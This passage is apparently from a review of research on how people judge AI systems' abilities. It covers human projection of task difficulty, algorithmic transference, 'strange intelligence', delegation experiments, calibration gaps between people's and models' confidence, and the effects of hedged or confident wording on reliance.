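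Another result complicates the idea that people simply treat a machine as if it were human. Among workers without feedback, those who thought they had done badly on a set also expected less of a human partner on that set, but their estimates for the AI changed much less. They seem to have assumed that questions they found hard would be hard for another person but not necessarily for a machine. Workers also expected higher correlations between topics for the AI than for a human partner, perhaps because they pictured the AI as the sort of general intelligence that the single scale describes, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

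To match the AI partner's strengths to those of particular people, the researchers used different language models for different topics and presented them as one system. This was a sensible way to isolate the workers' beliefs, but because the partner's profile was humanlike by design, the experiment could not show how badly the same beliefs would mislead someone using one real model. The experiment also covered only trivia, and the workers were not necessarily familiar with AI.

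### From one algorithm to the next

People can also assume that different systems share the same weaknesses. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on how one government algorithm's failure affects what people think of another. In the first study, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as was true, and half that a person had. The two groups then rated how likely an algorithm or a person, respectively, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to get benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

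The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and in a sample of people with a background in technology. It also remained when the researchers told everyone beforehand that between 35 and 40 percent of such calculations were wrong. People's scores on a test of knowledge about AI and algorithms made no difference to the gap.

Longoni and colleagues think the cause is that people see algorithms as more alike than they see people. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other, at 5.60 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46 for people. To test the explanation more directly, the researchers told some participants in a further study that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. Participants who weren't told this gave average ratings of 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. Those who were told gave 4.64 and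 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The information should not have removed the gap if participants had simply distrusted algorithms or held them to a higher standard. The gap also disappeared in another study when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

These are differences of half a point to a point on a seven-point scale, and participants expected the second human to make mistakes too. The studies also do not show that participants were wrong to be more suspicious of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues argue that they probably were, because government agencies build their systems separately or buy them from various suppliers. The same suspicion would be more reasonable for two chatbots that run on the same language model, since they may well fail on the same question. A person who tries one free chatbot and concludes that "AI" can't do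 something usually can't tell how much that chatbot has in common with the others.

The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that people forgive algorithms used in marketing more readily than they forgive humans. This need not contradict the benefits studies, in which people made predictions, because forgiveness is about blame. Someone can think an algorithm is less to blame for a mistake than a clerk would be and still expect the next algorithm to make the same one.

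### The case for strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to stop measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A system can do well with some of the many possible goals and environments and very badly with others. Reducing its performance to one number requires sorting tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. An equally plausible scheme could give a very different number, and they think no fact about intelligence determines which is right. Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because people have gaps too, such as a small working memory and slow arithmetic.

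They therefore distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which resembles ours, from *strange intelligence*, which doesn't. The difference is one of degree, and "strange" means only strange to us. They expect AI to remain strange because its construction, training and source of goals are so unlike ours. They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots "savant systems" because they exceed people in some abilities and fall short in others. She warns that anyone who waits for a machine that matches people in every ability before worrying about superhuman ones could be caught off guard.

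Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on a few tasks does not count against a system's general intelligence, and that a high score on a few tasks, such as an IQ test, does not show humanlike breadth. Their main example is image-recognition programs. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, as no person would, may be using real features of the image that people can't see, and it may still recognize objects under a huge range of other conditions. The mistake would place the program far below the human level if intelligence were a single quantity. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

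They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that even human skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with a century of positive correlations between test scores. They could accept those correlations without losing anything important, because a pattern found among people need not hold among machines. Their rule about single tests is also a little too strict, because if two skills go together at all across AI systems, success at one is some evidence of the other.

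### Why stronger models can still have strange profiles

A defender of the scale can reply that stronger models tend to be better at most things, as Li and colleagues' office tests suggest for models that are far apart. If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so it doesn't matter that the weights are arbitrary. Broad gains are also to be expected because developers often improve data and training while adding computation, and each change can help with many tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and thought a single line on a graph would describe the trend reasonably well over such a short period.

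This reply supports a ranking of models, but a user can't infer from it what any one of them can do. The invented figures below are for a typical adult and three models that differ only in a single general level of ability.

| | Contest mathematics | Translation | Exact word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Model B | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| Model C | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Typical adult | 2% | 10% | 95% |

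Across the three models, every pair of tasks correlates perfectly, so factor analysis would find one common factor that explains all the differences between the models. Yet each model is better at contest mathematics than at writing to an exact word count, while the adult is better at writing to the word count. The common factor misses this because a correlation ignores the average score on each task, which is where the models' unusual pattern appears, and compares only how far each model is above or below that average. For the same reason, factor analysis of human test scores misses the skills that everyone shares.

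Someone who learns that Model C beats Model B at mathematics could correctly predict that C also translates better. But they would be wrong to predict that C can keep to a word count, even though C is better at that than B.

Real models' skills are less tightly bundled than this belief implies. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. A model with a higher puzzle score was not necessarily more popular. Votes partly reflect taste, so this is only weak evidence that a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems with the same average may fail on very different tasks, one only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A buyer who saw only the averages would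 not know that the first system needs someone to check its simplest work.

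## Experiments on what people infer from hard successes and easy mistakes

Under the ability model, a hard success and an easy mistake are the most informative things a test-taker can do. Dreyfuss and Raux ran three experiments to find out whether people reason about AI this way. They use *human projection* to mean assuming that whatever predicts human success on a task also predicts AI success on it. In their theory, a person's estimate of how difficult a task is for an AI is a weighted average:

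perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

If λ is 1, the person judges the AI entirely by what people find hard, and if λ is 0, the person doesn't project human difficulty onto the AI at all.

### Predicting a chatbot's mathematics

The researchers needed tasks on which human difficulty was a poor guide to an AI's results, so that they could see projection clearly. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, from fourth grade to high school, many of them unavailable online. Adults recruited over the internet got 67 percent right. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent, but it failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly all the adults could do.

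The researchers call ChatGPT's performance uncorrelated with human difficulty, but their estimate is also consistent with a weak relation. The best-fitting line falls by about 8 percentage points over an 80-point range of human difficulty, with a similar standard error.

Participants expected a much steeper fall. Each of them tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that either ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) had solved each one. Neither group heard about the other, and accurate estimates earned a small bonus. On average, participants thought ChatGPT would solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. Those judging another person guessed about 85 and 30 percent. Participants rated ChatGPT above a person at every level of difficulty but still expected it to do worse on the problems people find harder. They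 overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person, which could mean that people project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may instead have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics. Among the tenth of participants who thought most highly of other people's mathematical ability, expectations of a person fell about as steeply as expectations of ChatGPT did.

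In the next part, 809 people judged ChatGPT and 231 judged a person. They estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw ChatGPT or the person get a different problem right or wrong, and then estimated the chance again. The different problem was either very easy or very hard for people.

A right answer to a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a right answer to an easy one. A wrong answer to an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a wrong answer to a hard one. These figures multiply the researchers' regression coefficients by the average gap in difficulty. For a human test-taker, the corresponding figures were about 16 and 11 points.

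The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that people overestimate ChatGPT after a success than that they dismiss it after a failure. This may be partly because participants always had to predict its performance on a hard problem. If ChatGPT fails an easy problem, a participant may think less of its ability but also feel that an easy problem reveals little about a hard one. A hard success creates no such conflict, because it suggests high ability and comes from a similar problem. Dreyfuss and Raux mention this possibility, but their design cannot test it.

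### Deciding which tasks to delegate

In the researchers' theory, experience may not correct a mistaken first impression of an AI. Suppose a manager has easy tasks and hard tasks, and an AI beats people only at the hard ones. The manager should give it only those. But a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will see it beat people at hard tasks, conclude that it has more ability than people, and give it the easy tasks too. Another who starts out pessimistic may never use the AI, and so never see evidence against the pessimism. In the long-run equilibrium, managers who fully project human difficulty use the AI either for every task or for none.

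Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to delegate 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and showed them whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems had a blue border and half a green one. People solved 78 percent of the blue problems and 23 percent of the green ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. At the end, participants decided who would do ten more problems of each color.

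Fifty-nine participants saw an AI called "Morgan," which had a humanlike logo and typed out its sample answers on the screen. The other 58 saw a "black box" with no human features or wording. In the Morgan group, 34 percent gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent in the black-box group. The best choice was to give the AI only the green problems, which 55 percent of the Morgan group and 73 percent of the black-box group did.

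Presenting the AI as a black box may have changed more than projection. Participants also expected less of the black box from the start and gave it fewer problems during the 60 trials, which could have made them less likely to hand it everything. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations, but the groups were small, with 34 and 15 percent representing about 20 and 9 people. In an earlier round with 309 participants, fewer people also gave the black box everything, but the researchers did not find that more people made the best choice. Many of those participants had apparently misjudged which color was harder for people, so the researchers labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later round.

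The mistake also lowered the expected score only slightly. With the best division of labor, a participant could expect 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI and 10.1 from giving everything to people. The researchers chose success rates to tempt participants into overusing the AI, so the 34 percent is not an estimate of how often managers overuse AI.

### Equally useless answers

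The third experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to the closest one in a stock of prepared questions and shows that question's answer, which the website's staff have already checked. When it fails, it often gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to put the seat is useless, and so is one about the best brand of baby food. But a person could more easily mistake the question for one about where to put the seat than for one about baby food.

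Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. In one group, the useless answers came from misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable for a human. In the other group, the answers were equally useless, but the misunderstandings behind them were rated less reasonable. Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups, but it fell 80 percent more in the second.

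Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Forty-nine percent of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen the unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, only 3.3 percent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 percent of the second (about 6) used it.

This experiment is better evidence than the mathematics one that people dismiss an AI after it fails, because the mistakes were real and changed what people did. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in its quality cannot explain the gap between them. It is less clear that the second group reasoned badly. Dewey measures the similarity of questions in its own way, and most of its answers are useful, so one absurd match may not be a good guide to the rest. But a program that confuses car seats with baby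 food could also be worse at other matches than one whose mistakes are on topic, and a user has no way to check.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is always an error. Someone who knows little about a system may reasonably start by judging it as they would judge a person. Learning about each task separately would avoid the false assumption but could take much longer.

### Inferences across subjects

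In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing an AI answer one question changes a person's belief about how it will answer another. They call the rule a person follows in making this change the *human generalization function*. They collected 18,972 judgments using questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles. Each time, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate.

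When the researchers paired questions at random in a pilot, most participants didn't revise their expectations. They then used a small language model called BERT to find pairs more likely to change people's minds and sampled those more heavily. The final collection therefore shows when people are likely to generalize, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. For random pairs of questions, the trained BERT model predicted that people would revise 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one of its examples, a right answer to a simple question about colors hardly affects expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong one does. The ability model makes the same prediction.

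The pilot seems to conflict with the finding of Kelly and colleagues that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated. But the workers in that study judged whole sets of questions and saw scores, which are much stronger evidence than one answer to one question. Participants in the pilot may also have thought some subjects were more closely related than others. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people expect ability in mathematics to go with ability in physics more than with ability in literature.

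A more recent experiment found that people do carry an overall impression from one kind of work to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three jobs: checking grammar (which it got right 30 percent of the time), planning a day's travel (60 percent) and answering questions about pictures (90 percent). The order of the jobs varied between participants. For every 10 points higher that participants estimated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one job, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

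The researchers consider users rational only if they don't let an AI's performance on one task affect their expectations for an unrelated task. That standard is too strict for real systems, whose skills may be related. In this experiment, though, carrying expectations over from pictures to grammar could badly mislead users.

Biswas and colleagues also found that people revised their estimates within a job at about half the rate Bayes' rule calls for. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), apparently a reanalysis of the same 7,200 trials, found that the reported estimates often didn't change at all. Once it separated out these cases, people's updating looked considerably less cautious. An unchanged number could mean that someone learned nothing, or that they round to the nearest ten. Some of the participants who didn't revise in the pilot by Vafa and colleagues may also have changed their minds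 too little to report it.

### How a stronger model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues worry that a stronger model can do worse once people choose what to use it for. Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

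A user who tries the first model may quickly learn to give it only arithmetic, but a user who tries the second may decide that it can do all three kinds of mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model has a higher error rate in use, though it also gives twice as many right answers. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as could easily happen with medical advice, the second user is worse off.

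The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, rather than observing people using the models, and compared these estimates with the models' answers in a sample of 500 question pairs. A model scored higher if, by BERT's estimates, people would be confident about its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When the weights suited a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99 percent sure of its answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

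At the 99 percent setting, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about the answers a model gets wrong, so GPT-4's score doesn't improve because it gets fewer wrong. The gap is also only about one percentage point of doubt, which is very small for a sample of this size. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse when people use it, but these figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 did. They are better evidence that people would have been about as overconfident in GPT-4's wrong answers as in a weaker model's.

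### An experiment where difficulty hardly mattered

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. Earlier research gave them good reason to expect this. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion* in 2015, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. That research compared algorithms with people, so it did not show that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more. Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2022. People in their study thought a predictive model was less accurate when it erred on "easy" tasks than when it erred on "difficult" or "impossible" ones.

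Factors other than difficulty can also affect how people judge a mistake. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked people to rate a simulated system that highlighted anyone near a railway track. Ratings depended on whether its mistakes were plausible to a human observer, but they depended most on where the people in the images were relative to the track, even though participants knew the system could not take this into account.

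Anthis and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of three to seven connected items. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would write the instructions themselves and earn $0.50 for each success. The bidding rules made it in their interest to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

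| Failures seen in ten attempts | Expected reward at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Bids fell as failures increased, as the researchers expected. But people who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

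The bids responded too weakly to failures to rule out an effect of easy mistakes. Going from one failure to five cut the expected reward by $0.20, but the average bid fell by only $0.06, perhaps because participants doubted their ability to write the instructions or disliked the gamble. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about $0.05, roughly twice the measured effect of two additional failures. Even if easy mistakes lowered bids as much as two additional failures did, the experiment would not have reliably detected it.

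Difficulty did affect how useful participants said they found AI, which the researchers asked before and after the task. Failures on simple diagrams lowered these ratings more than failures on complex ones (p = 0.036). People may think less of AI without becoming less willing to use it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar split. Extra information raised people's stated confidence in an AI's "over 21" judgments of images by 5.8 points, but barely changed how far they moved toward its recommendations. In the three-job experiment, however, Biswas and colleagues found that stated beliefs strongly predicted whether people let the assistant answer.

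The task may also have been a weak test. A seven-part diagram takes longer to draw than a three-part one, but most people could draw both, whereas in the mathematics experiment about 9 percent of adults missed the easy problems the AI had failed and 77 percent missed the hard ones. Participants also bid on eight new diagrams of varying complexity. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which would leave their average bid unchanged.

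Anthis and colleagues favor the explanation that the tool's failures were easy to learn. They showed the ten diagrams roughly in order of complexity and gave a summary at the end, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. People may not mind a tool with strange weaknesses if they know what the weaknesses are. The delegation experiment offers some support for this. Its problems were color-coded, and even with Morgan more than half the participants found the best division of labor. The parents who saw Dewey's mistakes saw only two, with no obvious pattern to learn. Anthis and colleagues propose testing the explanation by tying errors to something people are unlikely to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

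Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on complex ones. Other participants showed no such difference. The researchers corrected for the many comparisons they made, but the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be tested in a separate study.

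### How well human difficulty predicts AI errors

Human projection misleads people only to the extent that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether an AI will get it wrong. It was a very poor guide for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, but that model is long obsolete. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that questions people found easy were generally easier for language models too, but they found no level of difficulty low enough that users could trust the models not to make mistakes. In the same year, researchers who tested AI agents on ordinary computer tasks remarked, in a passage Dreyfuss and Raux quote, that tasks simple for people were often hard for the agents, and vice versa.

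These results may not hold for the models of late 2026. If a current model's success rate fell by about a third of a point for each point of human difficulty, participants in the first mathematics experiment would have been right about how quickly its performance declined. They would still be unprepared for any mistakes it made on easy problems.

Results about people don't go out of date in the same way. Anthis and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues decided in advance when their AI would fail, and participants in Vafa and colleagues' survey judged a model without knowing which it was. A new model would not change what these people inferred from the answers they saw. But people may judge AI differently as they gain experience with it, and the beliefs about ChatGPT's mathematics date from December 2023, only about a year after its release.

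The two experiments from 2026 only partly check the earlier ones, since neither repeated the mathematics test. The carryover between jobs supports the idea that people form an overall impression of an AI. The diagram experiment did not confirm that easy mistakes make people less willing to use an AI, even though parents who saw Dewey's stranger mistakes were less willing to use Dewey.

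## Experiments on fluent and confident answers

In most of the experiments above, participants could see whether the AI had succeeded. People who ask a chatbot a real question usually can't, because they don't know the answer, so they judge the reply partly by how it is written. A clear, confident explanation is itself an impressive performance, and people who infer from it that the answer is right can again be overestimating the AI based on a success.

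### ELIZA

The problem dates back to the first chatbot, ELIZA. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed it between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. It ran on rules that he could print in full. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. Given "I am very unhappy these days," it could take everything after "I am" and ask, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" It would have done the same with any other words after "I am." Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" and wants to seem sympathetic.

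Weizenbaum's main script made ELIZA reply roughly as some psychotherapists do. He chose this setting because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited it with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability" that, in his account, they had supplied themselves. Some were very hard to convince that the program wasn't human.

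Weizenbaum expected the illusion of understanding to end once people knew the procedure behind it. That was reasonable for ELIZA, whose rules worked in the same way whatever the user's words meant. Knowing that a language model predicts the next word is less decisive, because it does not show how much the model had to learn about chemistry or tax law to predict well.

### Language and thought

In people, fluent explanation is a fair sign of knowledge. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) points out that everyday sentences draw on the speaker's knowledge, reasoning and goals, so listeners can use them to learn about the speaker's mind. A person who can explain in detail why two drugs are dangerous together has usually studied the subject.

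Suppose people explain an answer fluently and confidently 90 percent of the time when they know it and 20 percent of the time when they don't. If a listener starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a speaker knows the answer, a fluent, confident explanation should raise that estimate to 82 percent. Now suppose a language model sounds fluent and confident on 95 percent of the questions it gets right and 90 percent of those it gets wrong. If the listener starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the model is right, the same kind of explanation should raise that estimate to only 51 percent.

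Training on human text pushes a model toward the second case because it teaches the form of a good explanation along with the facts. The form is much the same across thousands of subjects, so a model can learn it well even where it has learned few of the facts. Training on human ratings may weaken the link further. People tend to prefer longer, detailed explanations, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest that models trained on these preferences learn to be too convincing. They also suggest, though they tested neither hypothesis, that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, much as people feel surer of a choice after making it.

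Mahowald and colleagues divide language ability into two parts. *Formal competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers know to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep," even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. They also accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days." *Functional competence* is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, social understanding and a grasp of the situation. Asked about the meaning of life, GPT-2, an early model, answered grammatically but without much of a point, writing that "people are just machines" and that "everything about being with people" is tied to certain characteristics.

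Mahowald and colleagues name two fallacies that come from confusing language with thought: that whoever is good at language must be good at thought, and that whoever is bad at thought must be bad at language. Logically these are the same claim, since if good language guaranteed good thought, bad thought would prove bad language. The first leads people to see intelligence in a program like ELIZA. The second leads critics to conclude from a model's lapses in common sense that it is also a poor model of language. Yet by 2024 models' formal competence in English was already near the human level, while Mahowald and colleagues described their functional competence as patchy. Models have since become much better at some functional skills, as their Olympiad results show.

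Their evidence that language and reasoning can be separate comes from the human brain. The areas that process language respond when people read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program or listen to music. Some people who have lost almost all their language, usually after a stroke, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

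*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in an adult brain do not show that language and thought develop separately, and that language may shape thinking in ways these tests miss. This is a fair objection to sharply dividing language from thought in people, but the warning about machines still holds, because a model can write well about something it gets wrong however the human brain is organized. Fluency is still some evidence of knowledge. Mahowald and colleagues note that people put much of their knowledge into words, so a system that learns from text will pick up a good deal of it along with the grammar.

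### The calibration gap

Steyvers and colleagues measured the *calibration gap*, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on 350 multiple-choice questions each, from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o on 336 trivia questions. They measured the models' confidence using probabilities that chatbot users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "true."

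In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. To measure how far confidence was from the truth, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

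If people are 90 percent confident in a group of answers and 60 percent are right, the error is 30 points. The error was much larger for people than for the models. With GPT-3.5, people were off by about 29 points, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error was overconfidence.

Part of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the set was probably harder for the models than a typical one, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high even without being misled by the explanations.

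That can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75 percent of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78 percent on trivia. People's confidence was higher for the right one only about 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The models' explanations conveyed little of the information in their confidence about which answers were doubtful.

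In the second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations in nine styles. Each style combined a level of confidence ("not sure," "somewhat sure" or "sure") with long reasons, short reasons or none at all. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People trusted answers worded as "sure" more than "somewhat sure," and "somewhat sure" more than "not sure." They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with no reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. Steyvers and colleagues also cite research in which longer peer reviews seemed more persuasive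 even though they contained no more information.

The researchers then asked what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. To estimate this, they kept only the existing judgments in which the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In those judgments, people's confidence was considerably closer to how often the answers were right, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A system built to match its wording to its confidence might do better still, because users could learn over time that the wording was informative, or it might do worse if they stopped reading a phrase that came with every answer.

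Better judgment did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to answer, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model would have been right 39 percent. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't raise their scores, because people who rightly doubted an answer had no better one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhang and colleagues, who displayed an AI's confidence as a number. People accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions did not improve, since they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

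### "I'm not sure, but"

Users who doubt an answer can check it if they are free to look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me," and for the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like."

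| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The two hedging groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that the first person works better. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, it was the impersonal hedge that significantly reduced agreement.

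People without the AI, which was wrong half the time, did as well as any group. Of these people, 93 percent searched the internet, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the AI's unhedged answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those who saw its unhedged answers.

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked as a general warning. People in the first-person group were correct on about 74 percent of answers without a hedge and 76 percent of answers with one, compared with 64 percent in the group that never saw a hedge. Several participants wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to check its links or search for themselves.

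A warning of this kind can also lead people to reject the AI's right answers. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge lowered it by about 12 points and raised it by about 15. If these effects held for other systems, randomly placed first-person hedges would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 74 percent of the time, and impersonal ones only when it was right less than about 57 percent of the time. People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system again, a mild form of dismissal that the hedges would have caused even if the system's answers had been good.

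These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. Patients who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms may read its answers differently from workers paid to answer someone else's questions. Microsoft, where four of the five researchers worked, now lists first-person hedges among its design examples, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

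### Other phrases and other languages

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52 percent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent when it began "I am certain it's." These effects are large, but people had almost nothing besides the wording to go on.

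*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used a similar method with bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's," and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the AI 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese.

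To find out how often strong wording is misleading, the researchers had three models answer translated exam questions and include a phrase expressing their certainty. About 15 percent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, with rates of 11 percent in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the error rate averaged 49 percent across languages. Multiplying these error rates by how often people rely on strongly worded answers gives the chance that such an answer is both wrong and accepted. For GPT-4o, this was about 7 percent in English and 12 percent in Japanese.

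Rathi and colleagues treat these rates as evidence of overreliance. For GPT-4o, whether people relied on it too much depends on the stakes. Accuracy of 85 percent may be good enough for a trivia quiz but far too low for choosing a dose of medicine. In English, GPT-4o missed about 19 percent of all questions but only 11 percent of those it answered in strong terms, so strong wording was some indication of accuracy. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or not.

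A hedge may not mean the same thing in every language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, as is conventional in that language, and used weak phrases in 59 percent of its answers. But the bilingual participants discounted hedges more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging didn't protect them. Testing only English speakers would not have revealed this difference.

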